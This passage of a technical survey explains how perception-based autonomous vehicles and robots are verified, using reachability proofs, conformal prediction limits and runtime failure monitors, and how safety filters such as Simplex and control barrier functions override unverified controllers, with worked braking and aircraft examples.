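| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
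| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

On the greyscale version, Akinwande and colleagues resolved the whole state space, including the 38% that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. All but one of the previously undecided cells were safe. Both teams used the same image model, so the comparison is fair, although Cai and colleagues did not specify their hardware. Backward sets settled 3,774 cells, more than any other method, while joined steps settled only three.

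A resolved cell can be either safe or unsafe. More than a third of the greyscale cells are unsafe, and on the colour version the procedure resolved over 80% of the cells but proved only 47% safe. Most of the unsafe cells are not due to the network, however. With full braking, the car in the benchmark slows by about 7.9 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. A simple calculation shows that in nearly a third of the state space, the car is already too close and moving too fast for any controller to prevent a crash. The procedure also marks a whole cell unsafe if it finds one crash in it, even if other states in the cell are safe.

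To get the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues trained their own image model with about 29,000 parameters, because the earlier colour model, with 3.86 million, was too large for the verifier to handle. They also replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler design. A more accurate perception network can be much harder to verify. In a separate comparison, the verifier proved 120 cells safe in ten hours with the simple network but only 10 with a network of the original size. The larger network's average distance error was 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for the simple one.

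### How faithful is the image model?

The proof covers only the images the model can generate. In earlier models, the extra inputs had no physical meaning, so nobody could say which real conditions a given range represented. The new colour model has one extra input, the height of the sun, which varies from the horizon to directly overhead. A cell that passes is safe at every sun height if the model renders the scene correctly. The proof does not cover other changes, such as rain or a different obstacle.

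Akinwande and colleagues compared generated images with simulator images they had kept out of training. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, their colour model scored 0.82 and the earlier one 0.49. However, the images came from a driving simulator rather than a real camera, and the researchers acknowledge that no proof connects the model to the camera it replaces.

Geng, Li and colleagues removed the extra inputs, so their model generates one image for each state. They argue that meaningless inputs make the verifier consider many images the camera would never produce. Their results were 1.9 to 69 times as narrow as those from a model with extra inputs, and their images were closer to the real ones in all four tasks. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a model leaves out variation in the surroundings, which is what makes the problem hard. Removing spurious images makes the proof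 more precise, but one image per state is not enough to prove that a car is safe both at noon and at dusk.

### A statistical limit on perception errors

The other approach needs no image model. In the example of the car and the chain, engineers could analyse the rest of the system once they knew that the distance error was at most three metres. Conformal prediction can provide such a limit from past errors.

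Suppose engineers drive a car towards an obstacle nine times and note the largest distance error in each run. The errors, invented for this example, are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.6 metres. The engineers then plan a tenth run in the same conditions. If nothing sets that run apart from the others, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all ten. It has a one in ten chance of being the largest, so there is a 90% probability that it will be no more than 2.6 metres.

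In general, engineers sort *N* past errors, choose an acceptable probability of failure α, and use the *k*th smallest error as the limit, where

*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With nine errors and α = 0.2, *k* is 8 and the limit is 1.9 metres. With α = 0.05, *k* is 10, but there are only nine errors, so the method gives no limit at all. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 runs and a 99.9% guarantee needs 999. Reducing the chance of failure to one in a million takes 999,999.

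The calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or the workings of the network, but it requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Consecutive errors within a run are usually not exchangeable, because an object that is hard to locate in one image will probably be hard to locate in the next. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) therefore treats each whole run as a single sample, as in the example.

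*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) points out that the 90% figure is also an average over all the sets of nine runs that the engineers might have collected. Any one set may give a limit that is too low. With nine runs, there is a 13% chance that the largest error covers less than 80% of future runs. More runs make this less likely.

### The mountain car and the racing car

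Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) combined these limits with reachable sets in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. Perception errors are often much larger in some places than in others, so a single limit for the whole journey would be needlessly wide for most of it. The researchers divided the possible states into regions and calculated a separate limit for each. They split the allowed failure probability among the regions so that the chance of an error exceeding its limit anywhere in a run is at most 5%.

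The rest of the calculation assumes the worst case within those limits. If every error in a run stays within its limit, the car must stay inside the calculated reachable sets, so it stays inside them in at least 95% of runs. A car that leaves the sets won't necessarily crash, but the proof no longer covers what happens.

The first test was the mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first roll up the opposite slope to gain speed. One network estimates the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel image, and a much smaller one controls the thrust. The second test was a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner in a corridor. Its perception software uses 21 lidar distances to estimate the car's distance from its intended path and the error in its heading. A simple hand-written rule then steers fully left or fully right.

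For each car, the researchers generated 4,000 runs, used half to choose the regions and set the limits, and kept the other half for testing. They compared their method with an earlier one in which the limit depends on the time since the start of the run, not the car's state. For each method, the table gives the version with the smallest reachable sets.

| | Mountain car, limits by region | Mountain car, limits by time | Racing car, limits by region | Racing car, limits by time |
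|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each run | 90 steps | 90 steps | 50 steps (5 seconds) | 50 steps (5 seconds) |
| Total size of the reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 | 2.46 m² | 2.47 m² |
| Test runs with all errors within the limits | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |

For the mountain car, limits by region made the reachable sets 21% smaller but took five times as long. For the racing car, the sets were almost the same size, and the guaranteed distance from the wall rose only from about 20 centimetres to 21. The new method's advantage depends heavily on the task.

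The racing car was slow to verify mainly because of its steering rule. Whenever the range of possible errors could lead the car to steer either left or right, the verifier had to follow both paths, and each could split again. Geng, Waite and colleagues limited the number of paths by merging similar ones. With a limit of 25, the calculation took 49 hours but guaranteed only 9 centimetres of clearance from the wall. The 21-centimetre result used a limit of 300.

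### When new runs differ from the old ones

A conformal limit is valid only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, so distribution shift can invalidate it. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms among the possible causes.

In the mountain car study, researchers trained the perception network on clear images, then blurred the images in both the calibration and test runs to imitate a degraded sensor. The results show that the method can measure the effect of a known problem, but the researchers did not test what happens when a problem first appears after calibration.

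The car can also cause the shift. If engineers use the new limits to make it drive more cautiously, it will visit different states and receive different images, so the old errors may no longer be representative. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that updating the safety margins can invalidate the guarantee in this way, and adds a correction for the shift. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* mentions another remedy, weighting each calibration run, much as importance sampling does in simulation. To set the weights, engineers need to know how much more or less common each kind of run has become.

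Some researchers estimate the reachable set directly from sample runs, without using the equations of motion. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) cautions that a conformal set built this way will contain a new run with the chosen probability but may differ greatly from the full reachable set. It can omit rare states, including the ones that lead to a crash.

Engineers can also use the proof to decide the conditions in which a system may operate, called its operational design domain. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a wide range of conditions and tests whether the perception errors in that range are small enough for the safety proof to hold. If they are not, it narrows the range and tests again until the proof holds. Researchers used this procedure to find the lighting levels and sun angles in which an aircraft could land automatically.

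### How far this is from a commercial driving system

The braking benchmark has one stationary obstacle and images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the perception network in its colour version has 98,000 parameters. Mitra and colleagues note that perception networks can have billions of parameters, and that this rules out formal verification for most realistic state-of-the-art networks. Searching for failures cannot prove safety, but it works on much larger networks. Mitra and colleagues cite work that found failures in driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters.

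Traffic is as much of an obstacle as network size. The benchmark tracks two quantities, distance and speed, and a grid with 100 divisions of each has 10,000 cells. One moving car would add at least four quantities, for its position and speed in two directions, and a grid with the same divisions would have a trillion cells. At the greyscale benchmark's average of about six minutes per cell, checking them all would take around 100 billion hours on a graphics processor. Selective splitting would reduce this greatly, but a busy junction has many moving cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and each would add more quantities.

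Conformal prediction avoids the problem of network size because it uses only the network's errors. But to measure those errors, engineers need to know the true state throughout every calibration run, which is easy in a simulator and expensive on a road. A 5% chance of leaving the reachable sets during a five-second corner is also far too high for a robotaxi, and reducing it to one in a million would take about a million runs. Companies also keep retraining their networks, and Mitra and colleagues list transferring a proof from one version to the next as an open problem.

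## How can a system tell, while running, that its assumptions no longer hold?

A proof that a car will stop in time may assume that full braking slows it at 6 m/s² and that its distance estimates are never more than three metres too long. Either assumption can fail on a wet road or in fog, even when every part of the car is working. A runtime monitor raises an alarm when such an assumption fails. Some monitors compare the machine's motion with a physical model, some check whether the machine meets a written requirement, and others look for signs that a learned component has become unreliable.

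### Comparing motion with the proved model

A machine that moves has to monitor a condition stricter than the requirement itself, as in the earlier proof. If a car must stay at least a foot away from other cars, for example, checking for that distance isn't enough. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) explain in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that ordinary software can halt when it detects an error, but a car that is already too close to another cannot go back and try something else.

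Their method, ModelPlex, derives such a check from a safety proof. It takes two successive sets of measurements and tests whether the proved model allows any run that leads from one to the other. In the notation introduced earlier, the test is

⟨*car*⟩ (*x* = *x*<sup>+</sup>),

where *x* stands for the model's variables, which start at the earlier measurements, and *x*<sup>+</sup> for the later measurements. A theorem prover converts this statement into plain arithmetic in advance, so the car only has to insert the numbers. If the test succeeds, the safety proof covers the new state. If it fails, the car may still be safe, but the proof no longer applies.

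In the model, the car from the earlier proof brakes from 20 m/s to 17 m/s in half a second. On a wet road where the brakes work at half strength, it is still moving at 18.5 m/s after the same time. No run of the model produces that speed at that time, so the monitor raises an alarm.

ModelPlex can test decisions in the same way. If the planner chooses to accelerate 45 metres from an obstacle when the proved rule requires 47, no run of the model fits that choice. This works even if the planner is a neural network, because the test uses only the command and the measurements. The car can replace a bad command before it reaches the wheels, and Mitsch and Platzer prove that doing so preserves safety. A physical mismatch is harder to handle because it appears in the measurements only after it has affected the motion. Their theorem for this case guarantees safety if the fallback takes over as soon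 as the mismatch begins, but a real monitor detects it at least one measurement later.

Inaccurate sensors add to the delay. Suppose each speed reading may be wrong by up to 1 m/s, so a measured change in speed may be wrong by up to 2 m/s. On the wet road, the speed falls by 1.5 m/s in the first half second instead of 3, and sensor error could explain the difference. After a full second, the speed has fallen by 3 m/s instead of 6, which sensor error cannot explain. Mitsch and Platzer extended ModelPlex to allow for inaccurate sensors and imperfect actuators, but the monitor takes longer to detect a real mismatch when its tolerances are wider.

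### Measuring the margin on a requirement

A monitor that only passes or fails gives no indication of how close the machine came to failing. Strauss and Mitsch used ModelPlex conditions to measure this for control choices in simulation. Signal temporal logic has a more general measure, the margin of compliance described earlier, which Fainekos and Pappas called robustness in a 2009 paper. For the statement that a distance *d* exceeds a limit *c*, the robustness at time *t* is *d*(*t*) − *c*. The rules for longer formulas are:

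- "A and B" has the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" the larger.
- "Not A" reverses the sign.
- "Always" takes the minimum over the time interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

As before, a negative value means the machine broke the requirement. Suppose a car measures the gap to the vehicle ahead once a second.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (metres) | 14 | 11 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
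| Gap minus 8 metres | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

If the gap must always exceed 8 metres, the robustness is the smallest number in the last row, which is 1 metre.

A more realistic rule might allow short gaps as long as the car corrects them. For example, whenever the gap is below 10 metres during the first two seconds, it must exceed 12 metres at some point in the following two seconds:

G<sub>[0,2]</sub>((*d* < 10) → F<sub>[0,2]</sub>(*d* > 12)),

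where F means "eventually". "If A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so the value at each moment is the larger of *d* − 10 and the best value of *d* − 12 over the next two seconds. At time 0 this is the larger of 4 and 2, at time 1 the larger of 1 and 0, and at time 2 the larger of −1 and 3. The results are 4, 1 and 3, so the robustness of the whole rule is 1.

A monitor on a moving car has to work with an unfinished trace. At time 2 it can already establish that the robustness of the 8-metre rule will be at most 1. It cannot yet determine whether the car will obey the rule for correcting short gaps, because the car still has two seconds to comply. Robustness also measures only the size of the margin, not how fast it is shrinking. A one-metre margin is adequate if the gap is growing, but at a closing speed of 10 m/s it lasts a tenth of a second.

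### A patrol robot monitored with invariants

An invariant can give earlier warning because it accounts for where the machine could go next. In *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026), Nenchev and Sotiriadis apply this idea to robots that patrol a set of areas. Each area has an uncertainty score that falls while the robot observes it and rises while the robot is elsewhere. In their two-area example, each score grows by up to 15% a second when the robot is away and falls by at least 20% a second when it is there. The patrol fails if either score exceeds 4.

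Nenchev and Sotiriadis calculate in advance a set of positions and scores that the robot should never leave, and their monitor raises an alarm if it does. A simpler monitor would raise an alarm when a score reaches the limit. Calculating the set for both areas together took 3,319 seconds. Calculating a separate set for each area took 2.4 and 3.4 seconds, and the monitor then checks that the robot is inside both sets.

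They prove that the separate checks are equivalent to the joint one, with no extra false alarms or misses, if each area's score changes independently of the others and the calculations share the same workspace, permitted commands and limits on growth. Nenchev and Sotiriadis point out that in a forest-fire patrol, wind-blown smoke could break the independence assumption by raising the uncertainty of several areas at once.

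The guarantee has another weakness. Their definition requires the robot to stay inside the set whatever permitted commands it receives. Taken literally, this excludes every state with a positive score, because permitted commands could keep the robot away from an area indefinitely. A useful patrol monitor would check whether *some* sequence of commands keeps the scores below the limit. Checking each score separately would not be enough for this, because visiting one area takes time away from the others. In the example, the areas are three metres apart and the robot moves at up to 0.6 metres a second. If it is halfway between them and both scores are 3, it can reach either area in time, so both separate checks pass. But it can't reach both in time, and within three seconds one score will be about 4.6 if it grows at the maximum rate.

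The practical results are encouraging but limited. A real robot patrolled a labyrinth divided into ten areas and neglected two of them. The monitor raised its alarms before the scores reached the limit, and none were false. Three trials gave similar results. Each check took 0.3 milliseconds.

### Signs that a learned component is unreliable

No equation describes what a neural network should do with a camera image, so monitors for learned components rely on indirect signs. One sign is an input unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution. The monitor usually examines the network's features (the numbers it computes internally from an image) because they are more informative than raw pixels.

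A common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

*D*² = (*f* − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*f* − μ).

Here *f* is the list of features for the current input, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. If there is only one feature, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations from the average, so *D*² is 9. With several features, *D*² is also large for unusual combinations of values that would each be normal alone.

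Disagreement among networks trained on the same data is another sign that a system's assumptions no longer hold, because their outputs tend to diverge on inputs that the data did not cover well. Running several large networks at once is slow, so some monitors compare a single network's successive plans instead.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) combines this comparison with the Mahalanobis distance for robots driven by vision-language-action models. These models turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", into movements. A model typically plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so the unused part of the old plan overlaps with the new one. If the old plan had the gripper moving left and the new one has it moving right, the model may be failing. Plans also change during successful runs, so the method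 averages the disagreement over time, giving each new value a weight of only 10%. The average therefore takes seven planning steps to reflect half of a sudden jump in disagreement.

Of the two signs, disagreement was better at detecting jerky, erratic movement, and unfamiliar features were better at detecting a robot that kept retrying the same action. The combined monitor added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step. But it can miss failures in which both features and plans look normal, such as when the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), partly addresses this gap by having a vision-language model judge whether the robot is making progress. Adding detectors can also increase false alarms, because any one of them can trigger an alarm.

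### Predicting task failure

Engineers can train a monitor on recorded successes and failures instead of having it look for unfamiliarity or disagreement. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that uses the features of a vision-language-action model to estimate how likely the robot is to fail. In simulated tasks absent from its training, the monitor scored a failed run higher than a successful one 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best alternative, which compared features with stored successes and failures, did so 74% of the time.

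These percentages do not show whether the alarm comes in time. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came by the time the mistake became apparent. They set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, aiming for false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs. They also tried a stricter calibration that limits both misses and false alarms, and sets no threshold if the data cannot support both limits. It found a threshold in only 7 of 14 runs of the experiment, and the last two rows of the table average those seven. All the results come from simulation.

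| What the calibration limits | Tasks | Failures caught in time | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | Familiar | 73% | 19% |
| False alarms only | New | 62% | 37% |
| False alarms and misses | Familiar | 58% | 10% |
| False alarms and misses | New | 37% | 16% |

The second row shows the effect of distribution shift. The researchers aimed for false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs but got them in 37%, because they had set the threshold using familiar tasks. The false-alarm guarantee in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) also depends on new runs resembling the old ones, so it is weakest in unfamiliar conditions, when engineers most need the monitor.

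The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how often the robot fails. In Podolinsky and colleagues' main simulated dataset, 58% of runs failed, and about 86% of the alarms on familiar tasks were correct. If the same monitor were used on a robot that failed in 1% of runs, it would produce about 19 false alarms and 0.7 timely warnings per 100 runs, so only about 4% of its alarms would warn of a failure in time.

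An alarm is more useful if it comes with a reason. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) breaks a model's internal activity into named features such as "gripper near the bowl". Its monitor can therefore report what was unusual, such as the model being about to close the gripper before reaching the bowl. In simulation with one robot model, the monitor's score ranked failures above successes 99% of the time. A monitor that used the unprocessed activity did about as well but produced twice as many false alarms. Like the percentages for *SAFE*, the 99% does not measure how early the alarms came.

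### Could a clock do as well?

Many tests of failure monitors stop a successful run as soon as the robot completes the task but let a failing run continue to a time limit. A long run is therefore probably a failure, and a monitor can score well by raising an alarm once a run has lasted long enough. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing a monitor called FIPER with a clock that had no access to the robot's sensors. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that do not.

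The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. On the PushT task, it scored 97% and FIPER scored 71%. In a separate experiment with 816 new runs, changing only the rule for when a run ends raised the clock's score from 50% to 97%.

FIPER did at least as well on a measure that rewards early alarms, so its signals have some value. But a quarter of the way through the time limit, its balanced accuracy among runs still in progress was only 53% to 67% on the four tasks with enough data. Li and colleagues also measured how much camera images helped when added to information about the robot's position and movements. In their largest test, images raised the probability of ranking a failure above a success by 0.35 percentage points, short of the two-point target they had set in advance. They conclude that the monitors they examined have not been shown to give useful early warning. Podolinsky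 and colleagues avoid much of this problem by giving no credit for alarms after the failure, but their results on new tasks are correspondingly modest.

### False alarms, misses and delay

Lowering the threshold catches more failures, and catches them earlier, but causes more false alarms. When Podolinsky and colleagues raised their false-alarm target from 10% to 50% on familiar tasks, the share of failures caught in time rose from 53% to 92%, and the share of successful runs with a false alarm rose from 9% to 46%.

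Even a small false-alarm rate is a problem when a monitor checks often. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of them raise false alarms, that is 36 false alarms an hour, far too many for a robotaxi that pulls over at each one.

A common remedy is to act only after several consecutive alarms. Ahmed and colleagues require three, and Nenchev and Sotiriadis suggest a similar rule for noisy measurements. If errors on successive checks were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, which gives one false alarm in about 28,000 hours. But a reflection that causes a false alarm in one image will probably still be there in the next. Suppose that after one false alarm there is a 50% chance of another on the next check. The 36 false results an hour then come in about 18 bursts, a quarter of which last for at least three checks,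 so the rule reduces false alarms from 36 an hour to four or five.

Waiting for more alarms also takes time. Suppose the car's perception software has missed an obstacle 40 metres ahead, and the monitor has a 50% chance of detecting the problem on each check. At 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 metres to stop. It therefore has to start braking within a third of a second, which leaves time for three checks. The table assumes that detections are independent between checks.

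| Consecutive alarms required | False alarms an hour, independent errors | False alarms an hour, errors in bursts | Chance of an alarm in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 18 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 0.036 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 0.000036 | 4.5 | 12.5% |

Without the deadline, requiring three consecutive alarms would hardly ever cause a miss, because the monitor would eventually produce them. But it would need 14 checks on average instead of 2, and the car would travel another 24 metres during the extra checks. For a monitor that detected the problem on every check, the rule would add only two checks, or four metres. Requiring consecutive alarms therefore suits monitors that detect real problems reliably but produce isolated false alarms.

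### Correct alarms that come too late

On the wet road described earlier, the car starts to brake 37.25 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 21 m/s. After half a second, its speed is 19.5 m/s instead of the 18 m/s the model predicts. ModelPlex correctly raises an alarm, but by then the obstacle is 27 metres away and the car needs 63 metres to stop.

A faster version of this check would not have prevented the crash. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs almost 67 metres to stop if its brakes achieve only 3 m/s², so this car was already too close to avoid the crash by braking when it began to accelerate, 47.5 metres from the obstacle. Braking gently earlier might not have revealed the danger either, because the car could still have slowed at 2 m/s² on a road that limited it to 3 m/s². It would have needed another source of information, such as a rain sensor, or a following distance long enough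 for weak brakes.

The amount of warning a robot needs depends on the task. An alarm just after a failed grasp can stop the robot from repeating the mistake, but it cannot save a glass the robot has dropped. Engineers therefore have to compare the detection delay with the time left to act in each hazard. An average detection time does not show whether the alarm comes soon enough in the hazards that leave the least time.

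### Harmless surprises and familiar dangers

An unfamiliar input may be harmless. A car in a colour that was not in the training data is still easy to avoid. *SAFE* cites success rates of 30% to 60% for vision-language-action models on unseen tasks, so a monitor that raised an alarm for every unseen task would often interrupt a robot that was about to succeed.

The opposite error, in which the monitor accepts a wrong prediction, is more dangerous. A thin chain across a car park entrance changes only a small part of the image, so the scene may look familiar to the monitor even though the perception software misses the chain. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that networks often misclassify some of their own training images, so a familiar input does not guarantee a correct answer either. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All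 You Need*, therefore argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they reject wrong predictions. Their experiments showed that excellent results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety and do not reveal which monitor catches errors best.

Monitors can also miss the same problems as the system they check. Several of those above read the robot model's own features, so they cannot detect a chain that leaves no trace in those features. ModelPlex has a similar weakness with sensors. If every distance reading is six metres too long, the measured distance still shrinks at the right rate, so successive readings fit the model while the car drives into the obstacle. Nenchev and Sotiriadis acknowledge that an attacker who falsifies sensor data can hide a problem in the same way.

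A second check can lose most of its benefit if it tends to fail in the same cases as the first. Suppose the perception software misses one chain in ten and the monitor also fails on one in ten. If the failures are independent, both miss the same chain one time in a hundred, but if the monitor fails on half of the chains that the software misses, this rises to one in twenty.

Separate sensors reduce this overlap, and Nenchev and Sotiriadis also suggest comparing the robot's commands with its observed motion. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that components meant to back each other up may still share software, calibration or a power supply. Even a camera and a lidar that share no electronics may both miss the chain because it is thin.

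## How can a safety layer override a controller nobody has verified?

An alarm prevents a crash only if some part of the machine acts on it. A safety filter overrides the primary controller, which normally drives the machine, by changing or replacing its unsafe commands. Because the safety argument depends on the filter, the primary controller can be a neural network that nobody could verify, or even a human pilot.

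The filter still depends on the methods in earlier sections. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which testing provides the thresholds at which the filter intervenes, and verification provides the limits it enforces.

### Switching while there is still time

Simplex, a design from the 1990s, has a primary controller, a simpler backup controller and a rule for switching between them. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a version that repeats four steps:

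1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The filter predicts the state the machine would be in at the next decision if it followed that command.
3. The filter checks whether the backup controller could keep the machine safe from that state onwards.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the backup controller takes over immediately.

For example, the car from the earlier proof travels at 20 m/s and makes a decision every half second. Its backup controller brakes at 6 m/s², which stops the car in 33.3 metres. The planner has missed an obstacle and commands the car to keep going at the same speed.

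| Distance now | Distance after another half second at 20 m/s | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 35 m | 33.3 m | Command passes |
| 35 m | 25 m | 33.3 m | Backup brakes |

The car stops 1.7 metres short of the obstacle. A filter that checked only the present state would have let the car continue when it was 35 metres away, because it could still stop from there. Half a second later, the car would have been 25 metres away and would have hit the obstacle at 10 m/s even under full braking.

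The filter therefore has to keep the machine inside a safe set, which contains only states from which the backup controller can prevent a failure indefinitely. Engineers can sometimes calculate this set in advance, as with the stopping-distance condition *d* > *v*²/2*b*. For more complex machines, the filter can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre before each decision. The simulation has to end in a state where the machine can stay safe, such as a standstill or, for an aircraft that can't stop, a holding circle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these predictions become more sensitive to noise as the manoeuvre gets longer.

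Engineers also have to decide when the primary controller gets control back. An "unlatched" filter returns control as soon as a proposed command passes the check. In the example, this happens when the car has slowed to 2 m/s, and the planner then moves the car slowly towards the obstacle until the filter brakes again. This repeated switching, called chatter, can wear out parts and make the ride uncomfortable. A "latched" filter leaves the backup controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a person confirming that the machine can continue.

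### A backup controller that needs no proof

The original Simplex design requires proof that the backup controller works. That is manageable for a car braking in a straight line, but much harder for a group of aircraft avoiding each other. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced this proof with a check during operation. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes.)

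In one design, the backup controller proposes a complete plan that starts with the primary controller's command and should end in a permanently safe state. A decision module tests the plan on a model of the machine. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the plan it stored earlier.

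For instance, the plan at 45 metres might be to hold 20 m/s for half a second and then brake to a stop, and the module accepts it. At 35 metres, the same plan would end in a crash, so the module rejects it and brakes, following the rest of the stored plan. This works even if the backup controller has just failed completely.

Mehmood and colleagues proved that the system always has a safe plan if the first plan is safe, the decision module makes no mistakes, and the model covers everything that can happen to the machine. The system replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, and if it keeps the current plan, the rest of that plan is still safe. A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so they proved a second one about interference. The primary controller keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the backup controller always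 finds one, and the module always recognises it as safe.

They tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards each other from points around a circle. The backup controller used neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were intended for encounters between two aircraft, but the decision module had to keep all the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

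| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but caused wide detours. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their intended routes because it intervened only when needed to maintain the 1,500-foot limit.

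The half-foot margin with 15 aircraft was enough only because the simulated aircraft moved exactly as the model predicted. Mehmood and colleagues examined uncertainty separately, with seven simulated robots that had to stay 1.7 units apart. If a robot's position and velocity estimates can each be wrong by 0.1, its predicted position can be wrong by 0.46 after 3.6 seconds, because the robot follows a stored list of commands without correcting errors along the way. Two robots could then be 0.92 units closer than predicted, more than half the required separation.

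Calculating the robots' possible positions took about 1.5 milliseconds, but the F-16s needed far more computation. The simulation of one aircraft ran 55 times faster than real time. If a computer simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, so a real system would need faster or parallel computation.

### Safety as a game against the worst disturbance

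A filter interferes less when its safe set is larger. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest safe set by treating safety as a game in which one player chooses the machine's commands to avoid failure, while the other chooses the worst disturbance the model allows, such as a gust of wind or a swerve by another driver. The score is the smallest safety margin during the game. A state belongs to the safe set if the first player, starting there, can always keep the score at zero or above.

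Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the calculation, which works backwards from the final step:

*V*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) = min{ *g*(*x*), max<sub>u</sub> min<sub>w</sub> *V*<sub>k+1</sub>(*f*(*x*, *u*, *w*)) }.

Here *g*(*x*) is the current margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, and *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) is the next state after command *u* and disturbance *w*. *V* is the smaller of the current margin and the worst later margin, assuming the best command against the worst disturbance. At the final step, *V* equals *g*.

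Suppose a slope can add or remove up to 1 m/s² from the car's acceleration. The best command is full braking, and the worst slope reduces the deceleration from 6 m/s² to 5 m/s². The car then needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. At 45 metres, *V* is 5, so the state is safe. At 35 metres, *V* is −5, because the car would need another five metres to stop.

The resulting filter passes any command that keeps *V* at or above zero regardless of the disturbance, and otherwise applies the best command from the game. No filter with the same guarantee can interfere less. However, computers usually solve the game on a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as in the neural network proofs. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. A car's position, direction and speed take up four, so including a second moving car would exceed the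 limit.

Neural networks can approximate the solution for larger systems, but the approximation alone provides no guarantee. One remedy is to use the learned policy only to propose backup manoeuvres, each of which is then checked during operation, much as in Black-Box Simplex.

### Changing a command instead of replacing it

Switching gives the car either the planner's command or full braking. A filter can intervene more gradually by choosing the safe command closest to the one the planner wanted. Many such filters use a control barrier function, which is a function *h* of the machine's state that is zero or positive throughout the safe set. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

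*ḣ* ≥ −*kh*,

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and *k* is a positive number chosen by the engineers. While *h* is large it may fall quickly, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it can't fall at all. To qualify as a control barrier function, *h* must leave the machine at least one command that meets this condition from every state in the safe set.

For the car, *h* can be the distance left over after an emergency stop:

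*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*.

The distance *d* shrinks at a rate of *v*, and the speed changes at a rate of *u*, which is negative when the car brakes. This gives *ḣ* = −*v* − *vu*/*b*. Putting that into the condition and solving for *u* gives the highest acceleration the filter permits while the car is moving forwards:

*u* ≤ *b*(*kh*/*v* − 1).

The table shows this limit for a car at 20 m/s, with *b* = 6 and *k* = 1.

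| Distance to obstacle | *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

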